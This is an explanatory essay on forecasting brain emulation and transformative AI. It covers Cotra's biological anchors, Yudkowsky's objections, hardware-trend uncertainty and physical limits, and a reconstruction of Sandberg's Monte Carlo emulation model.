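*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known forecast of this type, though it is about AI in general. It estimated when someone could afford the computing needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Nobody knew how much computing that would take, so Cotra used several quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors, and gave each one a weight.

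The medians in the table come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of the work, and the weights come from Cotra. The unit is total operations over a training run, not operations per second.

| Anchor | What it assumes training requires | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | About as much computing as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
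| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after months or years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computing as all nervous systems did since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

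Cotra calculated some of the weights by subtracting one probability that a given amount of computing would be enough from another. She put the chance that the evolution anchor, or an anchor that needs less computing, would work at 90%, and the chance for the long-horizon network, or an anchor that needs less, at 80%. The weight on evolution is the difference, 10%. The same subtraction converts the probability that a level of detail is sufficient into the probability that it is required.

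Each anchor is a distribution several orders of magnitude wide, and the forecast adds them up in proportion to their weights. Cotra then combined the result with trends towards cheaper computing, larger budgets and better algorithms, which gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. If none of the scenarios in the last row of the table arrives by 2100, the 78% amounts to 87% of the scenarios in which some anchor is right. The forecast depends heavily on its inputs. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was 18% with Cotra's best guesses, 2% with conservative inputs and 45% with aggressive ones.

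Some of the anchors assigned a noticeable probability to amounts of computing that companies could already afford. Cotra removed most of this probability instead of assigning it to the present date. She argued that if so little computing were enough, some company would probably have trained such a system already. She therefore ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP, roughly what DeepMind used to train its StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, and discounted values up to 10^27 FLOP by decreasing amounts. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability this way.

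Copying this step for brain emulation would be a mistake. In the running example, deleting the spiking cases that are already affordable would cut the weight on spiking models from 40% to 31%. But nobody has a detailed scan of a human brain to run, so the absence of a working emulation is no evidence that spiking models are too coarse. Until such a scan exists, the affordable cases should stay in the distribution at the present date.

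### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain does about 10^13 operations a second and predicted human-level AI for around 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, close to Moravec's schedule, but human-level AI didn't follow.

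Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing AI needs given what they know. Forecasters can graph the available computing but not researchers' knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how much computing AI needs. The brain provides one data point about how much computing evolution needed, but evolution's methods were very unlike those of engineers.

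Yudkowsky compares forecasting AI from the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently. If so, putting wide ranges around several anchors and mixing them by weight doesn't help, since every anchor measures the wrong thing. He also expected forecasts based on today's methods to tend to be too late, because the computing researchers need keeps falling as they learn more.

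There are good replies to parts of this. An anchor can be informative without describing how anyone will build AI. If training a huge network by known methods would work, the date when someone can afford it is a rough upper limit on when AI arrives, because any cheaper method would only bring it sooner. Epoch AI describes Cotra's question as a "soft upper bound" for this reason. Computation is also a better yardstick than energy, since AI systems have improved fairly regularly as developers trained them with more computation. The crux is whether known methods would work with enough computation. Yudkowsky thought they probably wouldn't, in which case the anchors don't give even an upper limit.

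Cotra's model also accounted for better algorithms, with the computing needed for a given result halving every two to three years. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point because he expected researchers to find a different method rather than make the same one more efficient.

### What happened next

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that AI progressed mainly through more computing power and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed, and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected did not appear. But Cotra's median was about twenty years too late, so Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error.

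The article traces most of the error to one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra based her estimate largely on one study of image recognition, and wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. With smaller errors also corrected, effective computing, which counts both the amount of hardware and how well algorithms use it, grew 10.7-fold a year rather than the 3.6-fold her assumptions implied. When John Crox put the measured rates into a 2023 update of Cotra's model, its forecast for human-level AI moved to 2030.

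Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had noticed part of the problem earlier. He argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the growth rates instead of distributions. His *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gave a median of 2036 with his own inputs.

The weights on the anchors mattered much less. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's results. Which requirement is correct matters less when computing grows faster, because the gaps between requirements then take fewer years to cross. The anchors are spread at least as widely as the levels of detail. The standard deviation of their medians is about 3.1 orders of magnitude, against 2.7 for the levels. But effective computing for AI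 has been growing by about one order of magnitude a year, so 3.1 orders take only about three years. The hardware in the running example takes seven years to gain one order, so 2.7 orders take 19 years.

The dispute continued in 2025, when Yudkowsky called his earlier critique "clearly correct in retrospect" in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One reply pointed out that Cotra had predicted $1 billion training runs in 2025, while superforecasters, people with strong prediction records, said in 2022 that the largest run of 2024 would cost $35 million. Cotra's forecast was badly wrong about the date, but far better than many of the alternatives.

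Forecasters have since moved away from biology. The model behind *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) bases its computing requirement on the length of programming tasks that AI systems have been measured completing. Forecasts go out of date quickly even when they use recent measurements. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that software engineering forecasts she had made that January already looked much too conservative.

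### Why copying a brain is different

Yudkowsky's main objection is that engineers will build AI in a way that has little to do with the brain. This objection is weaker against forecasts of brain emulation, because an emulation has to work the way the brain does.

The energy comparison fails for the same reason. An emulation doesn't copy the brain's power consumption, so it doesn't need to run on 20 watts. But it does need to track and update the states of neurons and synapses, and the brain determines how many of those states there are. Even Yudkowsky, who dismisses the idea that general intelligence might require simulating every neurotransmitter, says he can imagine that uploading a specific human would require simulating neurotransmitter flows in extra detail.

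Two parts of the objection still apply. The date when hardware is sufficient is not the date of an emulation, just as Moravec's supercomputer was not human-level AI. Researchers will also keep learning how to run each kind of model with less computing, for example by updating synapses only when spikes arrive. The weighted-level method normally holds each requirement constant, so, like Cotra's model, it could give dates that are too late by underestimating software progress.

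Suppose better software reduced the computing needed at every level tenfold every 20 years, on top of the hardware trend. The gap would then close by one order of magnitude every 5.2 years instead of every 7, and the running example's dates would move from 2040, 2068 and 2089 to 2036, 2057 and 2073. But unlike AI developers, emulation builders can't keep looking indefinitely for designs that need less computing. Once a program does only the updates needed at the required level of detail, further gains have to come from hardware.

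## When the hardware trend is itself uncertain

The running example's dates of 2040, 2068 and 2089 assume that price-performance improves tenfold every seven years for the rest of the century. Estimates of that time from past data vary. AI chips since 2023 give a figure of 5.8 years. A dataset of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, compiled by Epoch AI, gives 8.3 years overall, 9.8 years for the top GPUs at any given time and 6.9 years for the models that machine-learning researchers typically used. These four figures have a standard deviation of 1.5 years. They also describe only the past, and the trend could drift or stop.

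### Why a trend error grows with the gap

Changing the rate moves distant dates more than near ones, as the recalculation of Grace's dates showed. In the running example, if a factor of ten took eight years instead of seven, the spiking date would be two years later, the compartmental date six and the metabolite date nine, because each order of magnitude in the gap adds a year.

Let L be the gap in orders of magnitude and D the years per factor of ten, so that the wait is D × L. If D and L are independent, the variance of the wait is:

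Var(D × L) = E[D²] × Var(L) + Var(D) × E[L]²

Here E means the average. Because D and L are independent, the average of D²L² is E[D²] × E[L²]. Subtracting the squared average wait, E[D]² × E[L]², and writing E[L²] as Var(L) + E[L]² gives the formula. The first term is the uncertainty about the gap, converted into years. The second is the uncertainty about the rate, multiplied by the average squared gap.

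With a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, the gap has a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 7.95. If D is exactly 7, the standard deviation of the dates is 7 × √7.95, or 19.7 years. If D has a standard deviation of 1.5 years, E[D²] is 49 + 2.25 = 51.25, and the variance is:

51.25 × 7.95 + 2.25 × 3.5² ≈ 435

The standard deviation is then 20.9 years, only about a year more. Doubling the uncertainty about D to 3 years would still raise it only to 23.9. (These figures leave past dates as they are instead of moving them up to 2026.)

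Uncertainty about the hardware trend adds little to the spread of dates because not knowing which level of neural detail an emulation needs already makes the spread so wide. If researchers found out which level is needed, uncertainty about the trend would matter much more, especially for the finer levels.

| Required level | Average gap | Spread if D is exactly 7 | Spread if D is uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
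| Unknown (40/40/20) | 3.5 | 19.7 years | 20.9 years |
| Spiking | 0.5 | 6.1 years | 6.2 years |
| Compartmental | 4.5 | 6.1 years | 9.2 years |
| Metabolite | 7.5 | 6.1 years | 12.8 years |

If the level of neural detail is known, the budget is the only uncertainty in this example besides the hardware trend, and it contributes 6.1 years of spread. Uncertainty about the trend doubles the spread of dates for a metabolite-level model and accounts for 77% of their variance.

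The formula would underestimate the spread if the levels with larger gaps also had slower trends. That is plausible, because compartmental models are less likely than spiking ones to benefit from the rapid progress in low-precision arithmetic.

### A steady but unknown rate

The simplest way to model an uncertain trend is to assume that growth stays exponential forever at a rate nobody knows exactly. If D follows a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.5, it has an 80% chance of being between 5.1 and 8.9. For a $1 million budget, the corresponding range is 8 years wide for the spiking date, 23 for the compartmental date and 35 for the metabolite date. The early part of the distribution of dates hardly changes, the middle spreads out, and the late part spreads further, both earlier and later.

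Putting the uncertainty on D gives a different forecast from putting it on the growth rate, which is 1 ÷ D. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.186 orders of magnitude a year. The average is 0.143, which corresponds to 7 years per factor of ten. But the two possible values of D are 10 and 5.4 years, which average 7.7. Uncertainty that is symmetric in the growth rate therefore delays the average date and gives the distribution a longer late tail.

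The relevant growth rate could also be slower than any measured in FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues give growth rates that amount to a tenfold increase every 4.2 years for arithmetic, 9.8 years for memory bandwidth and 13.7 years for the links between chips. Those rates are for speed, and memory's growth per dollar looks slower still. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, find that memory size and bandwidth per dollar grew by less than 6% a year, or tenfold in about 40 years.

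Simplifying the neurons may not avoid the problem. In *Telling neuronal apples from oranges*, Cremonesi and Schürmann (2019) analysed three published brain models, ranging from one with simple spiking neurons to one with detailed neuron shapes. They concluded that memory bandwidth and network delays will become severe bottlenecks for all three as the simulations grow. If data movement determined the date and the gap for a spiking model were still a factor of 100, progress at 9.8 years per factor of ten would put the date at 2046 instead of 2040.

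### A random walk

In a random walk with drift, each year's progress in price-performance is a fixed average, called the drift, plus a random shock. The next year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a bad year has a lasting effect, whereas in a steady exponential price-performance returns to the trend line.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, apply this model to the logarithm of a technology's cost. Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from m years of past changes and predicts τ years ahead. If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of K, the variance of the forecast error is:

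K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The correction for having to estimate K is also small unless m is small. The first term in the brackets comes from the accumulation of future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which repeats every year. With 20 years of data, the two terms are equal for a forecast 20 years ahead. Beyond that, the second dominates, and the forecast error grows almost in proportion to the horizon, as it does when the rate is steady but unknown.

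Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and milk. For each year in the data, they used only what was known by then to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in total. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies, because years of fast progress tended to follow one another. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this correlation, the formula fitted well. Beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast.

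Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. In natural logarithms, K, the size of a typical shock, is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the average yearly improvement. The running example improves by 0.33 a year, so its K is 0.27. In orders of magnitude, a typical shock is 0.12, nearly as large as the average yearly progress of 0.14. With 20 years of past data and Farmer and Lafond's allowance for correlated shocks, the uncertainty about price-performance is 0.8 orders of magnitude in 2040, 1.8 in 2068 and 2.6 in 2089.

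The table shows approximately where 80% of the dates fall for a budget of $1 million.

| Level | Known rate | Steady but unknown rate | Random walk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spiking | 2040 | 2036–2044 | 2035–2051 |
| Compartmental | 2068 | 2056–2080 | 2056–2092 |
| Metabolite | 2089 | 2072–2106 | 2072–2123 |

A random walk makes even the early dates uncertain, because a few years of slow growth can delay a spiking model by a decade. It also leaves more room for delay than for early arrival in all three ranges. Actual growth has also been uneven, according to Epoch AI's data since 2023.

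A different forecasting rule would not remove much of this error. The main alternative is Wright's law, which ties cost to the total quantity produced so far instead of to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two rules and finds that they usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

A random walk cannot represent a limit that stops costs from falling, and one of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data may since have reached one. The cost of DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, fell tenfold about every five years over a 37-year record. But *The Future of Memory* (2025) reports that its cost per byte has now been flat for more than a decade. A random walk with DRAM's own drift and shocks would have put the chance of ten flat years at about 1%. The plateau could be bad luck, but *The Future of Memory* attributes it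 to the tall, narrow capacitors in which memory cells store their charge. Etching these has become so expensive that smaller cells no longer cost less. *The Kernel's Write* (2026) gives a similar explanation and predicts that the plateau will outlast the current price spike.

### A trend with a ceiling

An S-shaped curve does. In the standard version, the logistic curve, price-performance after t years is:

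M ÷ (1 + (M/P − 1) × 10^(−t/D))

P is today's price-performance and M is its ceiling. Price-performance grows exponentially, tenfold every D years, while it is far below M, and stops growing when it gets close to M.

This kind of ceiling hardly delays the levels that remain affordable. A level becomes affordable two years later than on the exponential trend if the ceiling is twice what it needs, and seven years later if the ceiling is only 10% above what it needs. A level that needs more than the ceiling never becomes affordable. The ceiling therefore removes some or all of the late dates and leaves the early ones nearly unchanged.

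Growth could also slow long before price-performance reaches its limit. On a Gompertz curve, the growth rate is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude that remain. If the ceiling is seven orders of magnitude above today's price-performance, $1 million still buys a compartmental model in 2068 on a logistic curve, but not until 2121 on a Gompertz curve with the same initial growth rate. A gradual slowdown can delay the middle of the distribution by decades without making anything permanently unaffordable.

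Past data are little help in estimating the ceiling of a logistic curve. If the ceiling were 3,000 times today's price-performance, growth today would be only about 0.03% slower than on an exponential curve, a difference far too small to detect. Evidence about a ceiling therefore has to come from physics and engineering. Sandberg's Monte Carlo model relies on curves fitted to past data, an approach to which the economist Robin Hanson has objected.

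### How much room is left in current chips

Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors switch by charging and discharging, and almost all of the energy ends up as heat. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the minimum energy such a chip could use per operation. It adds the energy needed to switch the transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. It draws values for each input, such as the voltage or the number of transistors that switch, at random from a chosen range.

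"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule for the limit with 4-bit numbers. It assumes that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, which gives 2.9 × 10^14 with 16-bit numbers. An H100 reaches about 1.4 × 10^12, so the limit is about 200 times higher, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction.

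At the growth rates of recent decades, chips would reach that limit fairly soon. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of GPUs, while Del Sozzo et al. find 1.6 years for 16-bit arithmetic. Counting from 2023, a 200-fold gain would take until about 2044 at the first rate and 2035 at the second.

Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing, so an energy limit doesn't directly limit price-performance. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Cheaper manufacturing could lower the total cost even if energy efficiency stopped improving, but even free chips would need electricity. The table shows an emulation's electricity use at Ho and colleagues' limit, priced at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The lower figures are for 16-bit arithmetic and the higher ones for 32-bit.

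| Level | Power | Electricity per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spiking (10^18 FLOP/s) | 3 to 14 kilowatts | $3,000 to $12,000 |
| Compartmental (10^22 FLOP/s) | 34 to 136 megawatts | $30 million to $119 million |
| Metabolite (10^25 FLOP/s) | 34 to 136 gigawatts | $30 billion to $119 billion |

A $1 million project could never run a real-time compartmental emulation on such chips, whatever the chips cost. A large company or a government could, since the biggest AI data centres are already approaching a gigawatt of power, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A metabolite-level emulation would need as much power as dozens of those data centres.

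The same calculation gives a ceiling for the running example. If a project spent its whole $1 million on five years of electricity, it could draw about 230 kilowatts. At the efficiency limit, that power would support 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers or 6.7 × 10^19 with 16-bit numbers, which is 3.2 to 3.8 orders of magnitude above the example's 10^16 FLOP/s. This is enough for a spiking model, which needs an increase of two orders of magnitude, but not for a compartmental model, which needs six.

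Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* derives a lower ceiling from transistor size. The forecast uses data on 1,948 GPUs, whose speed depends almost entirely on how small the transistors are and how many processing cores fit on the chip. It assumes transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of an atom. On this model, GPUs stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

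Epoch AI converts this into 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar over a GPU's three-year life, which appears to be a mistake. A single GPU at the predicted speed would perform that many operations in three years, so the figure is right only if a GPU costs one dollar. If GPUs cost $30,000 each, $1 million would buy 3 × 10^15 to 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, no better than the running example's starting point.

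So far the forecast is holding up for the arithmetic it covers. NVIDIA's Rubin chip, at 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, has just entered the predicted range. AI chips have kept improving by other means, mainly low-precision matrix circuits, which the forecast leaves out. It also leaves out stacking circuits in three dimensions and assumes prices stay constant. Once designs stop changing, chips might become much cheaper, since manufacturers would no longer pay for a new generation every two years and buyers could keep each chip longer.

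Cotra's ceiling, which Epoch AI quotes, was much higher. She expected the cost of computing to level off about six orders of magnitude below its 2020 value, after gains from better transistors, specialised designs and cheaper production. At seven years per factor of ten, the cost has already fallen by nearly one of those six orders of magnitude. After the remaining five, a $1 million budget would still be just too small for a compartmental model, but $10 million would be enough.

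### Newer estimates and other technologies

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 builds on Ho and colleagues, so it adds less independent evidence than the number of publications suggests. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, take their figure of about two orders of magnitude for current technology from that estimate. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a more pessimistic floor for CMOS of about 100 femtojoules per operation. It cites Ho and colleagues, but their central estimate for 16-bit numbers is roughly 30 times lower, at about 3.4 femtojoules. If 100 femtojoules were right, an H100 would be within a factor of seven of the limit.

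Newer hardware suggests that efficiency gains are getting harder. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's Rubin chips are faster than the previous generation, but each draws about twice as much power, so they are not strictly more efficient per joule.

A different technology could make computing much more energy-efficient. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing one bit of information. Davidson and colleagues assume about ten erasures per 8-bit operation and get a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude beyond today's chips. At that efficiency, a metabolite-level emulation would draw only about 330 kilowatts. Real devices would probably fall short of this limit. Ho and colleagues think that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in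 principle go beyond Landauer's limit, but Ho and colleagues note that it would require substantially redesigned devices.

The history of computing gives some reason to expect a successor to CMOS. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* reports that the energy per operation has fallen by more than 12 orders of magnitude since the 1940s, when computers used vacuum tubes. Even a correct calculation of the limits of vacuum tubes would have underestimated how far computing could improve. But a successor also has to be cheap, and it might arrive decades after CMOS stops improving. The distribution would then have a long plateau in the middle before more levels of neural detail became affordable.

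Some levels of detail seem to need more computing power than will ever be available, on almost any assumption. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, estimates the most computing the world could do in a year with CMOS chips. The highest value in its range, 5 × 10^41 operations (1.6 × 10^34 FLOP/s), assumes very efficient chips that use the Earth's entire energy budget. A model of single molecules needs 10^43 FLOP/s, about 600 million times as much. Even chips at Landauer's limit would fall short by a factor of about two million. A forecast should therefore give "never" for such a model instead of 2215, the date from the exponential trend.

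### Putting probability on "never"

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that computing stays with CMOS and price-performance levels off 3.5 orders of magnitude above today's, and a 50% chance that new technologies sustain exponential growth. Spiking models become affordable for $1 million either way. Compartmental and metabolite-level models become affordable only if exponential growth continues, so half of their combined 60% probability moves to "never".

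| Model of the trend | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, known rate | 2040 | 2068 | 2089 | 0% |
| Exponential, unknown rate | 2038 | 2062 | 2090 | 0% |
| Random walk | 2037 | 2061 | 2097 | 0% |
| 50% chance of a ceiling | 2040 | 2068 | None | 30% |

The unknown rate and the random walk make the median earlier because they spread probability across the 28-year gap between the spiking and compartmental dates, as ranges of computing requirements also do. The ceiling doesn't change the 10th percentile or the median, but with it there is no 90th percentile date, because only 70% of the scenarios ever have enough computing.

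The conditional distribution can be badly misleading here. Among the 70% of scenarios that reach sufficient hardware, spiking models make up 57%, so the conditional median is 2040. Without the ceiling, the median was 2068. A ceiling can only delay or prevent an emulation, but adding it moves the median 28 years earlier because the slow scenarios drop out. Anyone who quotes a conditional median should therefore also give the probability of "never".

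That probability depends heavily on the budget. With $1 billion, a compartmental model needs only three more orders of magnitude of price-performance. If the ceiling has a mean of 3.5 orders of magnitude and a standard deviation of 0.7, as in Ho and colleagues' estimate, it has about a three-in-four chance of being high enough, and the overall chance of "never" falls from 30% to about 15%. Running the emulation more slowly has the same effect as a larger budget. At a hundredth of real speed, $10 million is equivalent to $1 billion at full speed, although each year of the emulated person's life would take a century.

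## Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

A forecaster can work out a distribution over dates by hand from three levels of detail and one hardware trend, but there are too many combinations when the budget, the trend and its ceiling are also uncertain. Monte Carlo simulation handles this by drawing a random value for each uncertain input, calculating the resulting date, and repeating this many thousands of times. The dates from all the runs form the distribution.

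Sandberg built a model of this kind for brain emulation in 2014. It covers the hardware, the time needed to scan a brain, and the time needed to turn the scan into a working model, so its dates are for an emulation itself, not just for a computer that could run one. The results below come from version 1.2 of the working paper.

### One run, step by step

Each run of the simulation produces one possible future:

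1. Draw the required level of detail. The average is level 5, detailed electrophysiology, and the spread is one level.
2. Look up the computing that this level needs, using the 2008 estimates.
3. Draw a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, evenly on a logarithmic scale.
4. Draw a future for price-performance. From N historical data points, pick N at random, so that some points appear several times and others not at all. Fit an S-shaped curve to the selection and extend it.
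5. Find the year in which the budget buys enough computing. If the curve levels off too low, there is no such year, and the run ends without an emulation.
6. Draw a year within the next 30 in which serious work on scanning whole brains begins.
7. Draw the time that scanning takes, from a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation of 10 years. If the result is negative, drop the minus sign. Add it to the starting year.
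8. Draw the time that the neuroscience takes, from a wider distribution with a standard deviation of 30 years. Add it to the same starting year.
9. Emulation arrives on the latest of the three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

A programmer has to fill in some details of the model, and the choices reconstructed here may differ from Sandberg's own code. In step 1, the program can draw a level from a normal distribution centred on 5 and round it to the nearest whole number. Levels 3 to 7 then have probabilities of about 6%, 24%, 38%, 24% and 6%, and levels outside that range share the remaining 1% or so. In step 4, the S-curve probably describes the logarithm of price-performance, because some of the fitted curves appear as straight lines on a logarithmic graph. In step 6, every starting year from 2014 to 2044 can be equally likely. In step 8, the delay can be the absolute value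 of a draw from a normal distribution centred on zero, so that half the delays are shorter than 20 years and one in twenty is longer than 59.

These probabilities give a 31% chance that a spiking model or something coarser is enough, compared with 40% in the running example. The chance that an emulation needs more detail than a compartmental model is also 31%, compared with 20% in the running example.

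Two runs worked by hand show how the steps interact. They differ only in the level of neural detail, and both use the running example's hardware trend instead of a fitted curve to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Run A | Run B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required level | Spiking (10^18 FLOP/s) | Metabolite (10^25 FLOP/s) |
| Budget | $10 million | $10 million |
| Hardware sufficient | 2033 | 2082 |
| Research starts | 2030 | 2030 |
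| Scanning ready (12 years) | 2042 | 2042 |
| Neuroscience ready (25 years) | 2055 | 2055 |
| Emulation arrives | 2055 | 2082 |

The hardware dates are 49 years apart, but the arrival dates are only 27 years apart because in run A the computer is ready 22 years before the neuroscience. Slow neuroscience therefore narrows the gap in arrival dates between levels.

### What 100,000 runs gave

Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. The main version uses price-performance data that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published in 2006. Earlier versions of the paper used data from the economist William Nordhaus, whose *The Progress of Computing* (2002) compares 187 computing devices from the past century and a half. A third version replaces the S-curve with a plain exponential.

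| Version | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S-curve, Koh and Magee data | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Exponential | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | 0% |

The dates in the table cover only the runs in which emulation arrives. If we also count the 20% of runs in the main version that never have enough hardware, the chance of an emulation is 20% by 2053, 40% by 2064, 50% by the early 2070s and 60% by 2080. Emulation arrives before 2040 in only 2.4% of the successful runs.

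The difference is larger with the Nordhaus data, where 51% of the runs fail. The conditional median is 2059, but the chance of emulation by then is only about 25%. The chance never reaches 50%, so this version has no median unless the forecaster drops the failed runs.

The chance of an emulation by 2059 is about 31% in the main version and 25% with the Nordhaus data, even though the Nordhaus data give a conditional median five years earlier. Their much lower ceilings turn many late successes into failures, which the conditional median leaves out.

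Sandberg also records which requirement was met last. In the main version it was hardware in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With the Nordhaus data, the figures are 32%, 51% and 17%. These percentages must leave out failed runs, since 51% of the Nordhaus runs fail for lack of hardware and only 32% count as limited by it. The 32% therefore understates the importance of hardware, which holds back more than half of the Nordhaus runs once failures are included.

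| Outcome, per 100 runs | Koh and Magee data | Nordhaus data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware arrives last | 45 | 16 |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 28 | 25 |
| Scanning arrives last | 6 | 8 |
| Hardware is never sufficient | 20 | 51 |

Hardware either delays or prevents emulation in about 65 of 100 runs in the main version and 67 with the Nordhaus data. The two data sets differ in how often hardware delays emulation rather than preventing it.

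A surprisingly early emulation would not show that a coarse level of detail had been enough. In the model, early arrivals have a wide range of computing requirements, because a well-funded or lucky project can also be early. For example, if price-performance improves tenfold every five years from the running example's starting point, a project with $1 billion can afford a compartmental model in 2041, only a year after the running example's $1 million buys a spiking one. Late arrivals are more informative because they more often involve demanding levels of detail.

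### Fifty years from the choice of curve

Replacing the S-curve with an exponential moves the median date from 2064 to 2115, even though an S-curve has a ceiling and an exponential doesn't.

The S-curve stays ahead of the exponential for most of this century because it can bend upwards to follow the recent speedup in computing and flatten later. According to Nordhaus, computing per dollar improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, and has grown by close to 50% a year since about 1940. The Koh and Magee data also begin with mechanical calculators. A single exponential has to average the slow and fast periods, so it grows more slowly than computing has in recent decades.

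A plain exponential also describes these data poorly. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested six measures from the Koh and Magee collection, including computing speed per dollar. For all six, they rejected steady exponential growth in favour of growth whose percentage rate rises over time. They fitted three such curves: one that reaches infinity on a particular date, one made of two exponentials with a bend between them, and one whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. All three fit the past about equally well but diverge widely when extended a few decades.

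Nagy and colleagues also found that data points close together in time tend to fall on the same side of the trend, but Step 4 picks points one at a time as if they were independent. The resulting curves are based on different selections of machines, but all rely on the assumption that progress is S-shaped.

Past data are a poor guide to where an S-curve will level off. *Sigmoids behaving badly*, a later paper by Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), helps to explain why. It describes a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Below that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so even perfect measurements could not tell them apart. A forecaster can still get an estimate by fitting a formula in which the early part of the curve determines the ceiling, but Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

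The 2014 model at least shows how little the data constrain future price-performance. Its 90% range for 2100 runs from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46 MIPS per dollar. One MIPS is a million instructions per second, and an instruction is a basic step such as adding two numbers or moving one. The range covers 37 orders of magnitude, compared with 28 for the computing requirements in the 2008 table, from level 3 to single molecules.

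The top of the range, 3.0 × 10^46 MIPS per dollar, is physically absurd. Sandberg cites an estimate that a computer storing bits in individual atoms could perform up to 10^40 operations a second per kilogram, so each dollar would have to buy three trillion kilograms of such a computer. This matters less for the arrival date than it might seem, because computing power beyond what an emulation needs doesn't bring the date any closer.

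The bottom of the range, 1.3 × 10^9 MIPS per dollar, matters more. At that level, $1 million buys about 10^21 instructions a second, but within the energy limits of today's CMOS chips it would buy fewer than 10^20 operations a second. In the main version, computing therefore has less than a 5% chance of levelling off where current chip technology seems likely to. The 20% chance of failure would be higher if the model treated that limit as a serious possibility.

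### A question about units

Sandberg says that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS, and equates this with models at roughly the proteome level. In the 2008 table, such a model needs 10^26 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom treat one MIPS as roughly 2.3 million FLOP/s, so 10^27 MIPS is about 2.3 × 10^33 FLOP/s, more than seven orders of magnitude above the table's figure. If the 10^27 were in FLOP/s, it would match the table's value for the next level, states of protein complexes.

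The simplest explanation is that a label is wrong, which would not affect the dates. A more serious possibility is that the program compared requirements in FLOP/s with price-performance in MIPS without converting units, which would make every emulation seem to need about a million times more computing than it does.

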